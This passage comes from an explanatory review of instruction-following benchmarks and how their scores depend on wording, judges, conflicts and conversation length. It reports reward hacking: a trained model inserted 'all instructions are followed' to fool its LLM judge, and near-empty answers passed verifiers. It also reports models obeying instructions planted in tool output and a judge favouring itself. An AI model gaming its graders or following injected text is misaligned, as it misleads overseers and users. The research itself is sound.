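| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
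| Never repeat a word | Repeat no word more than a set number of times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

So when a model trained on IFTrain improves on IFBench, some of the improvement is on close variants of constraints it practised. Three of the five IFBench constraints in this table belong to the words category, where Tülu 3's score rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, the largest gain among the four IFBench categories the team reported. But its format score also rose, from 35.2% to 64.3%, even though IFTrain and IFBench have less in common in that category. The training seems to have taught the model something beyond the constraints it practised, though it is hard to say how much without a score for each constraint.

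### Instructions that go against habit

To test models on unfamiliar instructions, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for the usual patterns in SFT data and wrote instructions that reverse them. They believe SFT leaves models with strong habits, because the people who write example responses nearly always give correct, tidy and well-formatted answers. Their benchmark, *Inverse IFEval*, has 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English.

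| Type | Questions | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question correction | 90 | Point out that none of the answers on offer is right |
| Intentional textual flaws | 86 | Make a set number of typing errors |
| Code without comments | 198 | Write code with no explanatory comments |
| Counter-conventional formatting | 82 | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | 186 | Answer ten easy questions and get only five right |
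| Instructional induction | 154 | Notice that a familiar-looking puzzle asks for something simpler |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | 108 | Obey only the last of several instructions that cancel one another |
| Counterfactual answering | 108 | Answer from a passage that contains a false statement |

A word counter can't check most of these, so an LLM judge grades the responses against a scoring guide for each question. The first version of the judge agreed with scores verified by human experts 88% of the time. Choosing the best judge model for each instruction type and improving its prompts raised agreement to 98%. That figure may be slightly too high if the team used the same responses to choose the judges and to test them.

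Some of the grading decisions are debatable. One prompt asks for descriptions of at least 23 high-protein foods and forbids "bullet point format". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote a numbered list, which the team counted as a failure, though a user might reasonably say that numbers are not bullet points. The question-correction type tests whether a model objects to a flawed question, which isn't really a matter of obeying a constraint. One example asks how many televisions two workshops make in 20 days at 36 and 40 a day. The answer is 1,520, but the options run from 1,516 to 1,519, and the prompt doesn't ask the model to point out errors.

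OpenAI's o3 had the best English score on Inverse IFEval, at 75.7%. It ranked highly on both that test and IFEval, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, but many other models ranked very differently on the two. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, which answers without reasoning first, fell from fifth place on IFEval to fifteenth on Inverse IFEval. It scored 40.3% in English, while the reasoning version of the same model scored 54.2%. The gap was larger in Chinese, at 43.3% against 70.6%.

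Reasoning can let a model check whether its usual kind of answer would break the instruction, which is consistent with the better IFBench scores of the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained to reason. Part of the change in rankings therefore reflects which models reason rather than which ones had been trained for IFEval.

The models could often produce the right response to questions they usually got wrong. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question from each of five models and kept the best one, four of the models scored around 90 or higher. This is consistent with their explanation that the models have stubborn habits, but they did not compare models before and after supervised fine-tuning, so they have not shown that it is the cause. They compare the instructions to the puzzles in an IQ test and don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves.

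### General skill or a second list

IFBench was unfamiliar to models when Pyatkin and colleagues tested them in 2025, but developers have since had access to its constraints and verifiers, as they have to IFEval's. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 using reinforcement learning with custom and open-source verifiers, and credits the IFEval and IFBench papers for the open-source ones. Pyatkin and colleagues released verifiers for both training and testing. Microsoft AI's description of its verifiers doesn't specify which of these it used, but the model had practised constraints of this general kind in either case.

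MAI-Thinking-1 scored 69% on IFBench, 19 points above Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Microsoft AI's own tests. Sonnet was slightly ahead on two other instruction-following benchmarks, scoring 86% to 85% on AdvancedIF, which uses an LLM judge to grade responses to complex instructions, and 57% to 53% on the multi-turn MultiChallenge. Microsoft AI also had people compare the two models' responses to 1,276 prompts, some written by experts and some taken from users of its Copilot assistant. On a scale from −1 to 1, the difference in instruction following was −0.01, with a margin of 0.02. Ordinary prompts may contain few constraints as strict as IFBench's, which would have given raters little chance to see an advantage, but an advantage limited to such constraints is not very general.

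The May 2026 scores also support this. Models from the same developer tend to score similarly, and size seems to matter little. Google's small Flash-Lite model scored 77.2% and its larger Pro model 77.1%. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that this skill rarely improves as a by-product of training for coding or tool use. If so, a high IFBench score mostly shows that a developer has worked on precise constraints. Jackson also thinks IFBench's wide range of constraints makes it harder to raise the score with narrowly targeted training.

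Targeted training can raise scores on some benchmarks quickly. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on MRCR, a test of finding and copying items in long texts. A much smaller model that Microsoft AI trained on 1,000 synthetic examples of the same kind of task scored above 90%. The company saw no evidence that such training made models better in general and stopped prioritizing the benchmark.

IFBench covers more varied tasks than MRCR, and Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments show that models improve somewhat on constraints they have not practised. The rise from below 50% to 83% therefore probably reflects both general skill and practice on IFBench's own constraints. To measure the general skill alone, evaluators would need constraints that developers have not seen, and IFBench no longer qualifies because its constraints are public.

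## Does the score survive a change of wording?

IFEval tests each of its 541 cases in a single wording. A model that writes at least 400 words when asked one way may stop short when the same request is worded differently. IFEval++ tests for this by adding nine closely related prompts to every original. A newer test, WISE, keeps the requirement fixed and changes only the sentence that states it.

### Ten prompts per case

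*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, which introduced IFEval++, begins with an experiment on word counts. Jianshuo Dong and colleagues turned 48 IFEval prompts into templates that could ask for "at least", "at most" or "around" 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten, which gave 10,944 prompts. The success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fluctuated as the number changed. Going from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, although any response that meets the first limit also meets the second.

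To build the full benchmark, they had a language model write nine new prompts for each IFEval case, three of each kind.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words |
| Rephrasing | The same request and limit in other words |
| Distractor | The original plus a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed constraint | "Around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words" |

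The verifiers check only the original constraints, not the distractor. Some constraints, such as answering in JSON, have no number to adjust, so the language model changes the task instead.

A faulty new prompt would make a good model look unreliable, so GPT-5-mini checked each one for mismatches between the prompt, the settings and the verifier's code. It caught 898 of 900 errors that the team had planted, and 2,997 of another 3,000. Accidental errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. If even 1% of the new prompts were impossible to satisfy, about 47 of the 541 cases would contain at least one.

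The benchmark's metric, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which the model passes all $k$ prompts:

$$\text{reliable@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{k} v_{ij}$$

Here $N$ is the number of cases, and $v_{ij}$ is 1 if the response to prompt $j$ of case $i$ meets every constraint under the strict rule and 0 otherwise. With $k = 1$, reliable@k is ordinary prompt-level accuracy. Unlike pass@k, which requires only one success in $k$ attempts, reliable@k counts a case as passed only if the responses to all $k$ prompts succeed.

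### How far scores fall

Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. GPT-5 was the most reliable, and its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on all ten, a relative drop of 18.3%. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B, which fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

GPT-5 passed the original prompt in 519 cases but passed all ten prompts in only 424. In the other 95 cases, it failed at least one of the new prompts.

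Changes of wording alone account for less than a third of these. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 489 cases, so it failed a rephrasing in only 30 of the 95. In the other 65, it failed only prompts with a distractor or a changed constraint, which may be harder than the original. For example, "around 450 words" leaves less room for error than "at least 400", and "around" was the hardest of the three relations in the word-count experiment. Dong and colleagues suspect that distractors and changed constraints make a response harder to plan.

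If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently with probability 0.959, it would have passed all ten in about 66% of cases ($0.959^{10}$). It passed all ten in 78%, so its failures must cluster in certain cases. If the new prompts are harder than the originals, the figure expected under independence would be lower and the clustering stronger. Qwen3-0.6B passed all ten in 120 of 541 cases, when about two would be expected if its passes were independent.

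Some of the clustering comes from the type of constraint. When all ten prompts had to pass, the average score of six strong models fell by only 3.1 points for instructions requiring a title, but by 41.0 points for instructions requiring a response entirely in capitals.

Newer models do better on this kind of test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on families of four related prompts that most people find easy, and counted a family only if the model succeeded in four runs of every prompt. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and averaged 85.8% on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on whole families, compared with 51.7% for the older GPT-5.5. But only 13 of the 136 families test constraints, and the benchmark includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed.

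In that study, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failing related prompts. The twelve best models scored 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would have if their failures were independent. GPT-5's results on IFEval++ were similar with sets of four prompts instead of ten. The model scored between 86.5% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of change, compared with the 84.6% expected if its failures were independent.

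### Wording or chance?

A model can also fail a prompt it passed before, because most services choose each token partly at random. To measure this, Dong and colleagues ran each of four models ten times on every original IFEval prompt and counted the prompts it passed all ten times.

| Model | One attempt | Same prompt, all ten pass | Related prompts, all ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 85.6% | 71.0% |
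| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2% | 67.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0% | 53.0% | 34.8% |

Repeating the same prompt lowers the scores a lot, and changing the prompt lowers them by another 12 to 18 points. This comparison is rough because the repeated runs used random sampling, while the runs on related prompts always took the most probable token. Still, repetition accounted for more than half of the total drop for the two Qwen3 models, so they must have been close to failing many of the IFEval prompts they passed.

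A drop on IFEval++ isn't by itself evidence that models memorised the original prompts. Reliable@k can't rise as prompts are added, because the original counts as one of the ten, and it would fall even if the new wordings were, on average, just as easy. An average over wordings need not fall. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which combines a reasoning model with one tuned to follow instructions, reports accuracy on a paraphrased IFEval divided by accuracy on the original. The combined model had a ratio of 1.01, although the reasoning model it started from did noticeably worse on the paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often fail a benchmark question as written and then pass a paraphrase of it, which memorisation alone wouldn't explain.

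IFEval++ also changes the order of models. Google's Gemma-3-27B is 17th of the 26 open models on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10. This ten-place rise exaggerates the change, since the models from second to eighth place on reliable@10 are only 2.2 points apart and each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gap between Gemma and the model ranked third on reliable@10 is better evidence. It shrinks from 7.0 points on IFEval to 1.6 on reliable@10.

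### One requirement, several sentences

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, built WISE to remove unequal difficulty. They wrote 100 short questions, such as "What is the largest planet?", and asked for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The question, target and verifier stay the same while the sentence stating the word count changes. Thirteen models each answered every version three times. The main results leave out two Gemini models because their recorded answers were so short that they almost never reached the higher targets.

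| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Jupiter is the largest planet" when asked plainly for five words. When the request was reworded to rule out any other word count, it added "here" to the end and failed with six words.

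The table suggests that negation, though an obvious possible cause, is not the whole explanation, because "do not fail to" did not lower scores. Zhan and colleagues then tested two more sentences, neither containing a negation, on the nine models whose settings they could match.

| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9% |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2% |
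| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8% |

A longer sentence with the number at the end and no negative word lowered the average score by 18 points, nearly as much as the "avoid" wording did. The effects also varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.0% with the "avoid" wording, slightly better than with the plain wording, but only 35.7% when the number came at the end.

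The effect varies with the constraint too. When the models had to use a given keyword exactly once, a plain instruction worked 77.4% of the time and an "avoid" version 44.3%. The "avoid" version failed mostly because the models left the keyword out. In a test that required bare JSON, the "avoid" version did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%. That reversal comes almost entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7% to 55%. DeepSeek Chat fell by eight points, and the other four models rarely passed with any wording. The models often wrapped the JSON in Markdown code fences, which counted as an error.

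These gaps are probably larger than anything a similar experiment would find on IFEval. Even with the plain wording, the models managed the exact count only half the time, so a small disturbance could easily change the result. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the models scored 89.4% with the plain wording and 80.6% with the "avoid" wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 100% to 98.7%. The models also had little room to plan, because answers were capped at 120 tokens and GPT-5.5's reasoning was switched off. Reasoning might shrink the gaps, since higher reasoning effort raised family scores on constraints by an average of 28.5 points in Kelly and colleagues' study.

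### Which model comes first

Zhan and colleagues found that changing the wording of an instruction changed the order of the models as well as their scores. They added four more ways of ruling out other lengths, ranked the eleven models under each wording, and counted the pairs of models that swapped places compared with the plain instruction. The most disruptive wording, "Use no word count except N", reversed 13 of 54 pairs (24.1%), excluding one tied pair. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 80.7% to 24.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead with 41.7%.

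Other wordings reversed between 7.4% and 18.5% of pairs, and chance could explain the lower end of that range. The team ran the plain wording twice, in separate experiments, and 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) swapped places between the two runs. The 24.1% is well above that level, while the 7.4% is below it. Opus 4.8's fall is also far too large to be noise.

### Would anyone write it that way?

Few people would tell a chatbot to "use no word count except eight". If only wordings this unnatural lowered scores, the drop would matter little in practice. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) argues that automatic rewording in paraphrase research often produces text unlike anything real users write, and recommends checking each paraphrase for realism as well as meaning. Its experiments covered social bias and general knowledge, but the same point applies to constraints.

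Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether the plain instruction and each of the five wordings from the ranking test required exactly N words. For every wording, at least 90% of the answers were yes. The answers were unanimous for both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet models scored 12.2 points lower with the second, so ambiguity can't account for that gap. These answers don't address the complaint about realism, though, because people can understand a sentence that they would be unlikely to write.

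The objection is a good reason to discount the worst results, such as the 24.1% of reversed pairs, but wording still matters when the sentences are normal. "Do not use more or fewer than N words", which an editor might well say, lowered the score by about ten points. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which could appear on any application form, lowered it by 18 points.

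### What one wording can support

An IFEval score depends less on any one wording than a score from a test that uses one template throughout, because IFEval's prompts word the same constraint in different ways. A score of 95% is a fair estimate of how often the model meets constraints like these when someone states them once, in a typical way. Scores can also show which of two checkpoints does better on the same prompts, if the lead is large enough.

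The score is much weaker evidence about any particular sentence. Suppose a letting agency builds a tool that adds the same instruction, "the total number of words should be exactly 100", to every letter it generates. An average over other people's wordings could greatly overestimate or underestimate how often the model follows that sentence, so the agency would learn more by testing the sentence itself. The surrounding text matters too. Dong and colleagues found that giving a model a persona in its system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's message, could lower reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

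For benchmarks, Zhan and colleagues recommend publishing the average over several wordings, the worst result, the gap between best and worst, and any changes in ranking. The average is the safest of these to compare across models. The worst result depends heavily on which wordings the evaluator included. In WISE, the worst result was 28.9% with the original six wordings and 18.7% in the set with the new ones.

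Testing extra wordings costs more money, since a full run of IFEval++ needs ten times as many responses as IFEval. It also doesn't protect against targeted training. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of the same IFEval cases, leaving out only exact copies of the test prompts, its reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to over 45% within about 200 steps. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions slightly lowered the score.

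## Which instructions are beyond a short program?

Program-checked tests leave out conditions such as a friendly tone, which no short program can judge. IFEval also leaves out some conditions that a program could easily check, such as a word limit set five messages earlier or in a system prompt, because each of its prompts is a single message with no system prompt.

### Grading with a rubric

To test for tone, audience or scope, researchers usually write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the response, and have an LLM judge answer them. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,645 prompts, each written by human experts along with a rubric. Each single-message prompt contains at least six instructions, on matters such as tone, style, length and things to avoid. One rubric, for a request about hiking in the Ozarks, has seven questions, including whether the response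 lists the hikes from shortest to longest and whether it replaces two trails from the previous answer. A response passes only if the judge answers yes to every question.

GPT-5 scored highest in the team's 2025 tests, averaging 77.9%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.8%. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, reached 86% in Microsoft AI's 2026 tests, so models seem to have improved quickly, though the two teams' settings differed somewhat. The scores don't show how often models fail ordinary requests, because the experts kept only prompts that a model had already failed.

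### Earlier messages and standing instructions

Two of AdvancedIF's three categories cover instructions that IFEval has no place for.

| Category | Prompts | Turns, on average | Questions per rubric | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complex request | 402 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% |
| Instructions from earlier in the conversation | 736 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| Instructions in a system prompt | 507 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% |

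The system-prompt rubrics are the longest, which gives a model more chances to fail and may explain part of its lower score there. Rubric length doesn't explain the lower score in the middle row, where the rubrics are the shortest of the three but GPT-5 scored 13 points lower than on single requests.

MultiChallenge is harder still. Its 273 conversations test for failures such as forgetting an earlier instruction. Sonnet 4.6 scored 57% on it in the same Microsoft AI tests.

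### When instructions conflict

A letting agency's system prompt might tell a chatbot to answer only in English, and a tenant might then ask for an answer in Polish. Developers generally want the system prompt to take priority over the user, and the user to take priority over any text that the model reads through a tool, such as an email or a web page. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts covering both kinds of priority, running each configuration five times.

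| Model | System prompt over user | User over tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Without conflicting instructions, the models averaged over 96% on both kinds of task, so they were mostly capable of doing the tasks. When tool output contained conflicting instructions, they protected private information fairly well (80.3%) but kept to the right format or language only 49.8% of the time. A program can check many format requirements. A high IFEval score shows that a model can meet such requirements, but not that it will keep meeting them when other text contains conflicting instructions.

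Some models don't favour the system prompt over the user. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes eight models given conflicting instructions from a system prompt and a user, all involving constraints that a program can check. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of an instruction made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, and the researchers could predict from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% in a test limited to four conflicts.

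Sometimes the right response to an instruction is to refuse it. A verifier that checks only for compliance would count a correct refusal as a failure. McCauley and colleagues tested models with system prompts of increasing strictness. Average compliance was 78.3% with a plain rule, 93.2% when the prompt also warned against attempts to override the rule, and 85.0% when the model also had to give a prescribed refusal. Adding the refusal requirement lowered DeepSeek V3.1 from 88.6% to 41.1% but raised Qwen3-235B from 70.6% to 82.0%. To pass at that level, a model must both keep the rule and give the refusal, so the lower average doesn't mean that models broke the rule more often.

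These refusals enforce an operator's rule. Refusing dangerous requests is a separate behavior, which developers test with safety benchmarks and which fine-tuning can weaken.

### Several constraints across a conversation

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, combined several of these difficulties. Their benchmark has a program-checked split and a judge-checked split. They built the program-checked tasks in four steps:

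1. A language model takes a request from an existing dataset and strips out every requirement about the form of the answer, which leaves only a topic.
2. The software draws one to three of IFBench's constraints, leaving out combinations in which one constraint makes another impossible.
3. A language model in the role of the user plans four to ten messages about the topic and works the constraints into them. The first constraint always goes in the opening message. A program discards the task if the rewording has changed a number or a quoted phrase.
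4. A strong model, either GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, plays the assistant and then writes up to eight final responses. The task survives only if at least one of them meets every constraint.

After balancing the mix of constraints and conversation lengths, the team had 1,245 tasks. Each model receives the whole conversation, including the earlier assistant messages, and writes only the final response.

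For the judge-checked split, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new conversations and rubrics modelled on AdvancedIF's. The 1,471 tasks average 6.8 rubric questions, and 529 include a system prompt. Programs answer about a fifth of the questions, such as whether a response contains an emoji, and LLM judges answer the rest.

The filter in step 4 addresses the common objection that some tasks in hard benchmarks may be impossible. The tasks that pass it can still be hard, since a model that succeeds once in eight attempts may fail the other seven. In an analysis of 1,168 program-checked tasks, there were 421 that none of the 14 models completed.

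The filter may also give an advantage to the model that did the filtering. Claude Opus 4.6 alone wrote the trial responses for the judge-checked split, so it can solve every task there, and it came first on that split.

| Model | One constraint | Three constraints | All program-checked tasks | Judge-checked tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 31.6% | 48.4% | 72.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 22.8% | 36.2% | 70.9% |
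| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 15.3% | 31.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 38.6% | 13.5% | 28.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 12.1% | 27.5% | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.5% | 10.2% | 26.2% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.9% | 10.7% | 25.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 32.5% | 11.2% | 23.5% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 30.2% | 11.2% | 22.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 27.2% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 61.8% |
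| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.5% | 7.0% | 18.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.0% | 8.4% | 15.8% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 19.7% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 4.2% | 11.9% | 55.4% |

The best model met every constraint on 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. The team could test only models available at the time, so today's best score may be higher.

The models' ranking also depends partly on the settings. The Gemini and Claude models reasoned before answering, while all the others except GPT-OSS 120B answered directly. In a separate experiment, turning reasoning on raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6%, which would have put it in second place, but also lengthened its responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000.

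Some responses only narrowly failed. In one task, each sentence of a poem had to begin with the last word of the previous sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 followed a sentence ending in "sea" with one that began "Sea-light", and the verifier rejected the poem.

### Number of constraints

On average, the 14 models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Each constraint was no harder to meet when combined with others. Models satisfied between 33% and 40% of constraints however many a task had, but each added constraint gave them another way to fail the task.

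If failures had been independent, the pass rate with three constraints would have been about six points lower, roughly half the observed rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that some tasks make every constraint harder, so failures tend to occur together. Their filter may also contribute, because it removes combinations that even a strong model can't manage. Without it, the pass rate would probably have fallen more steeply from one constraint to three.

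### Ten turns or fifty

Conversation length had no detectable effect on the pass rate. Between four and ten user messages, the estimated pass rate rose by 0.53 points per extra message, with a standard error of 0.46. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to +1.4 points per message, so over the whole range it includes a loss of about two points at most. Models also met constraints from the opening message as often as they met more recent ones.

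This result covers only conversations that are already four messages long. Seven of the models were also tested on IFBench, which puts the same kinds of constraint in a single message, and all seven scored higher on it. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 51.0% on IFBench and 38.6% on ComplexIF tasks with a single constraint. The mix of constraints differs between the two tests, so the conversation may not be the cause of the lower scores, but ComplexIF can't rule out that models follow constraints less well when going from one message to four.

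Models clearly do follow instructions less reliably in much longer conversations. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, built 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They took their constraints from real chats, such as a demand that every answer be snarky, and dropped any that models would follow without being told. An LLM judge checked every response. The average results for 11 models were as follows.

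| Constraints | Fall in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, set at the start | 26% |
| Three, all set at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, rising to three | 63% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% overstates the effect of length, because the first turn had one constraint and the last had three. But constraints seemed harder to follow when they were added gradually than when they were set all at once. As soon as the third constraint was added, accuracy fell below that of conversations that started with all three.

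When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to about its initial level. The models could therefore still follow new instructions late in a conversation, and mainly had trouble continuing to follow old ones.

Besides length, ComplexIF and SEQUOR differ in where the earlier assistant messages come from. In ComplexIF a strong model wrote them, and many already obey the constraints, so the model under test has good examples to continue from. In SEQUOR each model continues from its own answers, so a mistake at turn 12 is still in the conversation at turn 13. Most of SEQUOR's models were also fairly small. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12% with a single constraint, but 25% with three and 40% when constraints accumulated.

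### How much depends on the judge

Xu and colleagues had three LLM judges grade the same responses to the judge-checked tasks. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 5.0 to 8.7 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient, passing 68.1% of responses on average, while GPT-OSS 120B passed 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. A score on such a test therefore means little unless the report names the judge.

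Every pair of judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97. A correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and one near 0 means they are unrelated.

Individual verdicts were much less reliable than the rankings suggest. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 94.5% of the questions they judged, but about 90% of answers pass under any judge, so two judges would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

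$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. With $p_e$ at about 0.85, the agreement of 0.945 gives a kappa of about 0.63. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The other two pairs of judges had kappas of 0.57 and 0.53. Errors of this kind mostly cancel out over 1,471 tasks, but they matter when someone uses a single verdict to decide whether a response is acceptable.

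A judge may also favour some models over others. Xu and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own responses and found none. The scores they report from Opus 4.6 as a judge look more suspicious. It rated itself 8.3 points higher than the other two judges did on average, and rated Claude Sonnet 4.6 higher by 8.0 points. For models from other developers, the difference was 2.1 to 6.5 points. All three judges still ranked Opus 4.6 first.

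Judges also disagree with people. When He and colleagues compared their judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, with human experts, it had an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 means the judge missed nothing and raised no false alarms. Llama 4 Maverick, used as a judge without special training, scored only 0.52.

When He and colleagues used an LLM judge's verdicts as training rewards, the model learned to mislead the judge by adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. The team trained a better judge and added two questions to every rubric, one about odd self-praise and one about unfinished endings.

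One way to limit these errors is to have the LLM judge check fewer constraints. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model splits an instruction into separate constraints and writes short programs to check those that code can verify. An LLM judge checks only the rest, such as a positive tone. On 820 labelled examples, the system was considerably more accurate than LLM judges alone. It still relies on a language model to sort the constraints correctly, and no checker can settle a question on which reasonable readers would disagree.

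### One ability or several?

All these tests are supposed to measure instruction following. If they measured the same ability, a model that did well on one test should do well on the others.

An early study suggested otherwise. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on many selections of training examples and tested the resulting models on IFEval and AlpacaEval. When the selections were small, the two scores were weakly correlated. With larger selections, models that did better on IFEval tended, if anything, to do worse on AlpacaEval. The two tests have different aims, but developers were using both to measure instruction following.

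Newer studies report much higher correlations. The rank correlation is 0.92 between ComplexIF's two splits and 0.82 between its program-checked split and IFBench. The two halves of IH-Benchmark have an ordinary correlation of 0.83.

The models in these studies vary far more than Diddee and Ippolito's did. When a study includes both a 4-billion-parameter model and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model will probably score higher on almost any test, so scores on different tests will correlate highly even if the tests measure different things. Among models of similar strength, noise and particular skills account for more of the difference in scores.

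In ComplexIF's results, the same seven models take the top seven places on both splits, but the rank correlation within that group is only 0.43, an imprecise figure with so few models. Still, checkpoints from one training run are more alike than these seven models, so when a developer is choosing between them, a lead on one instruction-following test may be weak evidence of a lead on others.

When tests are less closely related, the ranking of two models can reverse even if their scores are far apart. In May 2026, Grok 4.20 was among the leaders on IFBench, more than 20 points ahead of every Claude model listed. But on conflicts between a user and tool output, it scored 61.2%, compared with 100.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

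Within a single test, results also depend on the instruction. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on business writing tasks with up to 20 constraints. It found that compliance varied with the type of constraint, the number of constraints and their position in the list, and that different models had different weak points.

Training can also raise a model's score on one benchmark while barely changing its score on another. He and colleagues used rubric-based rewards to raise Llama 4 Maverick from 51.4% to 58.1% on AdvancedIF, while its IFEval score went from 89.9% to 90.0%. The IFEval score had little room to improve, so this doesn't prove that the two benchmarks measure separate skills. But a developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that the training had done nothing.

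Following an instruction can also interfere with the task itself. *KCIF* (Murthy, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked models multiple-choice questions and added simple instructions, such as to write the correct answer in capitals or to add one to it if it was a number. GPT-4o chose the right option 81% of the time, but its score fell by 29 points on average when it also had to transform the answer. Separate tests of knowledge and of instruction following would have missed most of those failures. The models date from 2024, and later ones may do better.

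Programmers often give instructions of this kind. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added five rules that a program could check to each of 2,195 programming problems, such as a maximum line length or a particular style of documentation. When 31 models were given all five rules at once, the best followed every rule on 46.8% of everyday programming tasks (Claude 4 Opus) and 41.0% of contest problems (GPT-5). None of the rules concerned what the code should do, yet adding them reduced the share of correct solutions by about 6% on average.

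Zhong and colleagues then compared their results with ratings from LMArena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. For everyday programming, ranking the models by instruction following matched people's preferences better than ranking them by correctness. For contest problems, ranking by correctness matched better. In both cases, a weighted mixture of the two scores matched better than either one alone.

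## Can a response pass every check and still fail the user?

The model DeepSeek V4 Pro received a request with an instruction to include exactly five numbers, and it returned little besides five numbers. The response passed because the verifier only counts numbers. Three LLM judges gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

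In a comparison of frontier models, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that even these models can get full credit for responses with almost no content. Their paper, *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, uses a program to score each response for constraint satisfaction and LLM judges to rate its quality as an answer to the request alone.

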